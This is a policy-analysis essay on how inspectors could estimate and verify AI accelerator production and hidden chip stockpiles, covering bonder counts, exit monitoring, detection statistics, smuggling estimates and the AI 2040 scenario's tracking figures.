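Logs are useful only if the host cannot change them without being detected. An operator could delete the record of a night's work before the inspectors arrive if the data come from the plant's own software. Inspectors would therefore want their own counters, with tamper-evident seals and digital signatures that reveal any later change to the data. Monitoring the invented state's 100 bonders would not require equipment on an unusual scale. Scher and colleagues cite an IAEA system with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

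The host also has reason to be suspicious, since a foreign device on a production tool could be used for spying or sabotage. For data centers, Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices that both sides have vetted. Joint vetting could work for bond counters too, and a device that only counts should be easier to vet than one that analyzes AI computations.

A digital signature confirms that nobody has altered a secure counter's record, but the record may still miss bonds if the operator finds a way around the sensor. Inspectors would therefore have to compare it with other evidence. To hide 5 percent of its bonds, the invented state would have to keep 6.1 million a year off the counters and explain why 6.1 million DRAM dies and 511,000 base dies had entered the plant but apparently never reached a bonder. A state that controlled its own die supply could falsify the die records too, but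 inspectors could then look for mistakes across several sets of records.

### Counting packages at the exit

If inspectors could count every finished package as it left the plant, they would not need to estimate output from tools. An exit count requires no data on throughput, utilization or yield, and it exposes fewer trade secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union used a version of this method at three missile assembly sites, where monitors lived nearby and checked what came out without entering the plant.

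Missiles are much easier to monitor this way because the monitors could ignore anything too small to hold one. The hypothetical state makes about 2,900 accelerators a day, and inspectors would have to check every box, waste container and employee leaving the building.

The tool estimate would then serve as an important cross-check on the exit count, because inspectors at the exit cannot count accelerators that leave by another route. A narrower band would make the check more sensitive. With the unaided band, about 40 percent of the invented state's output could bypass the exit before the exit count fell below the bottom of the band. A factor of 1.04 would reduce that share to about 4 percent, or 39,000 accelerators a year.

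That precision would require the intrusive access that an exit count was meant to avoid. A compromise would be to combine the exit count with sealed bond counters. Sampling packages at the exit would reveal the product mix, so the band factor would be 1.19 without access to yield data. About 16 percent of output, or 170,000 accelerators a year, could still leave unseen without contradicting the tool estimate.

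Neither exit monitors nor bond counters can measure what a plant made before inspectors arrived. For that period, inspectors would still depend on the number of bonders, the dates the machines started running and any purchase and scrap records the operator had kept.

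## Whether the estimate can reveal a hidden stockpile

A count of tools can reveal a hidden stockpile only if the stockpile is larger than the error in the count. For the invented state, an inspector without special access estimates output at between 0.64 and 1.82 million accelerators a year. Whether that range is narrow enough depends on how many hidden accelerators would matter.

### How many hidden accelerators would matter

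In the 1980s, US officials judged the verification of nuclear treaties by whether they could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Applying that standard to accelerators requires deciding how many hidden accelerators would be significant and how soon inspectors would have to detect them. Chip inspectors have no agreed equivalent of the "significant quantity" that nuclear inspectors use, so they would have to work from the limits in proposed AI agreements.

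The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has some of the strictest limits. It bans concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Training runs above 10²² FLOP (single arithmetic operations) need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that upper limit.

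The table shows how quickly a hidden stock could reach those limits, assuming that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training achieves 40 percent of that rate.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 230,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

By this standard, a thousand hidden H100s would be significant, because they could complete an illegal training run in a month. An estimate of annual output would be far too slow and too imprecise to reveal them in time.

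Some military uses need even fewer chips. A few dozen can run an existing AI model for a military user, and no estimate of a country's production could detect so few. C4ADS (2026), a US organization that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and reports that the military is acquiring advanced US chips and AI models trained on them.

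If the danger is that a secret project overtakes the rest of the world, a hidden stockpile would have to be much larger to matter, and its share of the world's computing power is more important than its absolute size. *Plan A*, a list of research questions from the US nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make the fastest phase of AI progress about six times slower (80 percent range: 3.5 to 8). A project with a small share of the world's chips would therefore fall well behind, unless the others had stopped.

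The two standards also give inspectors different deadlines. If the limit is a thousand H100s, they have at most a few weeks after the chips start running, but they may have years if the concern is a secret project catching up with the rest of the world. A stockpile in a warehouse allows more time in both cases, since the state still has to install and power the chips.

### From accelerators to H100-equivalents

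A limit on computing power also requires converting accelerators to a common unit, because they differ so much. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines an H100-equivalent by processing performance, which it describes as most relevant to training and a good proxy for running finished models.

The think tank IFP estimates that producing 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, and that each H200 exported displaces 1.7 times its own processing performance. This implies that a B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200 (1.7 ÷ 0.75). The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, so 100,000 accelerators as powerful as B200s would equal about 230,000 H100s.

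The same memory could support much less computing power in a different product. The 800,000 HBM stacks in 100,000 B200s would fill about 133,000 H200s, which use six stacks each and together provide only 133,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector who found 800,000 stacks missing would therefore also need to know which logic dies the state had.

Chinese chips are weaker still. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei in 2025 work out to about 0.66 H100-equivalents per chip, so 100,000 Huawei chips would equal about 66,000 H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projected that the gap would reach seventeen times by 2027. An inspector who knew the exact number of hidden accelerators but not their design could be wrong about their computing power by a factor of three or more.

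### Diversion from a declared plant

Suppose the invented state declares its expected output of 1.08 million accelerators a year but makes 1.18 million and hides the other 100,000. Its bonders would have to handle about 219 dies an hour, instead of the 200 the inspector assumes, and it would need extra interposer wafers.

The inspector raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds the declaration by more than a set threshold. As in the plutonium calculation, a test with 5 percent false alarms and 95 percent detection requires a hidden surplus of about 3.3 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a random error in the estimate. The threshold is half that surplus.

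Each half equals one side of a 90 percent band, so the band factor K gives both points:

alarm threshold = declared output × K

output detected 95 percent of the time = declared output × K²

To catch the diversion of 100,000, the inspector therefore needs:

K = √(1.18 ÷ 1.08) = 1.045

The standard error would have to be about 30,000 accelerators, or just under 3 percent of the declared output. The next table shows the test results for the unaided estimate and for the band factors that different inspection measures might achieve.

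| Band factor | Surplus that triggers the alarm | Surplus detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.69 (unaided) | 740,000 | 2.0 million | 9% |
| 1.28 | 300,000 | 690,000 | 15% |
| 1.19 | 200,000 | 450,000 | 21% |
| 1.11 | 120,000 | 250,000 | 40% |
| 1.04 (full inspection) | 43,000 | 88,000 | 98% |

Without inspections, the state could hide about 740,000 accelerators a year and still have an even chance of avoiding the alarm. At the B200's performance, that is 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Hiding 100,000 would trigger the alarm only 9 percent of the time, barely more often than an honest declaration would.

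Full inspection would be just good enough to reveal a hidden stockpile if inspectors can achieve the assumed factor of 1.04. A dishonest operator who pushed every measurement error in the same direction could raise the factor to 1.06, and the smallest surplus inspectors could detect would then be about 133,000.

Accepting more false alarms helps only a little. Even with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, inspectors would need a band factor of about 1.06 to detect 100,000 hidden accelerators 95 percent of the time. That rate might be reasonable if an alarm led only to a closer look at the plant's records, but it would be harder to accept if each alarm led to a public accusation.

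Repeating the test every year would not solve the problem, because an error in the assumed throughput would recur each time. An honest state with unusually fast bonders could trigger an alarm every year, and a dishonest state with slow bonders could keep hiding a surplus.

A state could also divert fewer accelerators at a time. If it hid 100,000 over four years, it would divert 25,000 a year, or 2.3 percent of declared output. To detect that, inspectors would need a band factor of about 1.012, even if they added all four years together, because total declared output would grow as fast as the stockpile.

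### Missing bonders and an undeclared line

A band factor of 1.69 matters much less when the inspector is looking for a plant that should not exist. If ten bonders are missing from the records and perform like the invented state's other bonders, they could supply memory for about 108,000 finished accelerators a year, with a 90 percent range of roughly 64,000 to 180,000. Even the low end would justify a search for the machines.

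The missing machines could be harmless, since an owner may have scrapped them, resold them or used them for processors. To use them for accelerators, the state would also need 12.3 million DRAM dies and about a million base dies a year, as well as logic dies, 113,000 substrates and more than 7,000 interposer wafers. A gap in the records for any of these parts would strengthen the case for a hidden line. An inexperienced crew with a stack yield of 25 percent could supply memory for only about 30,000 accelerators a year.

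The longer a hidden line runs, the fewer bonders it needs:

| Years of operation | Bonders for 100,000 accelerators, central estimate | At the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Inspectors would therefore have to account for all but a few bonders. Public purchase data are far too imprecise for this. The earlier tally of orders reported since mid-2023 ranged from 335 to 464 machines, and the difference of 129 machines could support production of about 1.4 million accelerators a year at the example's rate.

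Toolmakers know exactly how many machines they have sold, so inspectors with access to sales ledgers could start from a reliable total and then try to find the machines. If ten out of 500 were missing, inspectors would need to look for about 130 chosen at random to have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one was gone. If only two were missing, they would need to look for 388, and it would be simpler to check all 500.

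A complete search of one maker's customers would still miss bonders from other suppliers. A state with its own toolmaker could build unrecorded machines, and inspectors would have to count the parts going into the toolmaker's factory or rely on informants.

Chips from a hidden line may be easier to find once the state starts using them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100-equivalents. To keep 230,000 H100-equivalents below that limit, the state would have to spread them over at least 23 sites, which would make large training runs harder. Satellites would not find chips sitting unused in a warehouse.

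### Whether 5 percent accuracy is realistic

Inspectors might not need to estimate production if intelligence agencies could count the chips that already exist. People who discuss a possible US–China agreement disagree about how accurate such a count would be. Optimists think either country's agencies could probably estimate the other's total to within 5 percent, which would be enough for a basic agreement. Neither country has had much reason to hide its chips so far, so ordinary business records should exist, and during negotiations both governments could help by proving how many chips they have.

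Skeptics reply that published estimates are much less accurate than that. For example, Bloomberg's figure for Huawei's 910C output in 2025 is less than half of SemiAnalysis's. Skeptics also doubt that intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Official records might not resolve the disagreement either, since China and the United States could each reasonably distrust production figures from the other's chipmakers. Neither side would have long to check them if the negotiations were urgent.

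The skeptics have the better evidence for now, though it comes from public sources. ChinaTalk gives a band factor of 1.63 for China's total computing power. An estimate accurate to within 5 percent would need errors about ten times smaller on a logarithmic scale. Secret intelligence could be that accurate, but nobody outside the agencies can check. Much of the optimistic case also depends on governments choosing to cooperate, and a state that planned to keep a hidden stockpile would cooperate selectively.

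Whether a 5 percent error is small enough depends on what the agreement requires. Suppose a state has a million accelerators, inspectors miss 50,000, and the state destroys an agreed share of the 950,000 they know about.

| Agreed cut | Intended remainder | Actual remainder | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 525,000 | 5% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 145,000 | 45% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 59,500 | 495% |

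The same counting error matters little after a 50 percent cut, but after a 99 percent cut it would leave the state with almost six times as many accelerators as the agreement allowed. A rougher count could be enough for an agreement that only capped future growth.

### The 98.5 percent estimate in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes in more detail how two rival governments might find each other's chips. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the project estimates the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most chips would be in data centers too large to hide, and governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as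 Nvidia and TSMC.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the search in stages. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1 percent of sales still have no known destination, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners took the chips out of service. Satellite images reveal data centers containing half of those chips. Both governments then offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

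In the scenario, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. Hamamoto notes that the scenario does not use the 98.5 percent figure. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's list of research questions quotes an estimate from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. If China began a year before the deal, it could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Alexander's remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of that range, so it may be a pessimistic case rather than the expected one.

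These small percentages represent very large numbers of chips. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 percent of the scenario's world total, that total is about 280 million, and 1.5 percent of it is 4.2 million, which is more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the computing power China has today. The supplement's median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project. The invented state would take about seven months to make that many if its accelerators performed like B200s.

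The AI Futures Project can accept such a large remainder because it expects a hidden project to progress slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that a state using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about the plan, argue similarly that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This argument holds only if the open projects keep advancing and their best methods do not leak. Under a treaty that halted AI development everywhere, the open projects would no longer be advancing, and the same 4.2 million H100-equivalents would be far more dangerous.

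Current public evidence falls well short of 98.5 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 78 percent of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has also identified facilities that house 15 percent of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. Governments that could demand records and enter buildings would do much better. But a government can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and the last few percent are likely to be the hardest to find because someone may be hiding them.

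The estimate also relies on declarations. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's initial count, and that many of the necessary verification systems do not yet exist. The AI Futures Project acknowledges some of the uncertainty, saying that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could significantly improve the analysis.

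Sales records also cover only chips that a company admits to making, so they would not reveal accelerators made on an undeclared line or diverted before the first recorded sale. A count of tools could provide a coarse check on those. To detect that 1.5 percent of all accelerators were missing from the sales records, with the same error rates as before, inspectors would need a band factor of about 1.008 for world production. Even full inspection in the invented example narrows it only to 1.04.

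### Smuggled chips and earlier stocks

A national tool count misses all smuggled accelerators, because they were packaged with another country's tools. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000, so almost all of the range above its lower limit is an allowance for undocumented smuggling.

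The two ends of that range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or about 570,000 accelerators with the B200's performance. An inspector could measure every bonder in China perfectly and still not know whether the country had those chips.

A count of tools worldwide would include the smuggled chips in total production, and inspectors could subtract the chips they had located, but the error would still be too large. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, which would be 660,000 chips if they were all H100s. An error of four percent on 20.2 million chips is about 800,000 chips, probably more than the number smuggled under that estimate.

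Investigators have found some of these chips by other means. C4ADS used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace the routes. In the university purchases, the chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, and sellers without official credentials handled the deals. Such records can identify a particular buyer, but they give only a minimum for the total because a careful smuggler would leave fewer records.

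A state can also stockpile parts before an agreement begins. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that US plans to restrict HBM exports leaked nearly six months before the rules took effect in December 2024, which gave Huawei time to store a year's supply. Foreign plants made both that memory and the TSMC dies that Huawei obtained in violation of export controls, so counting Chinese bonders and lithography machines would not reveal either. An agreement on AI chips would probably take longer than six months to negotiate, and a state that expected limits could use that time to buy memory, substrates and finished accelerators legally.

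Inspectors would therefore need an inventory of existing chips and parts at the start of an agreement, as well as estimates of new production. If that inventory left the number of smuggled chips as uncertain as it is now, ten years of perfect production monitoring would not reduce the uncertainty. The hidden chips would become a smaller share of a growing world total, but there could still be enough of them to violate the agreement if the threshold is 1,000 H100-equivalents.
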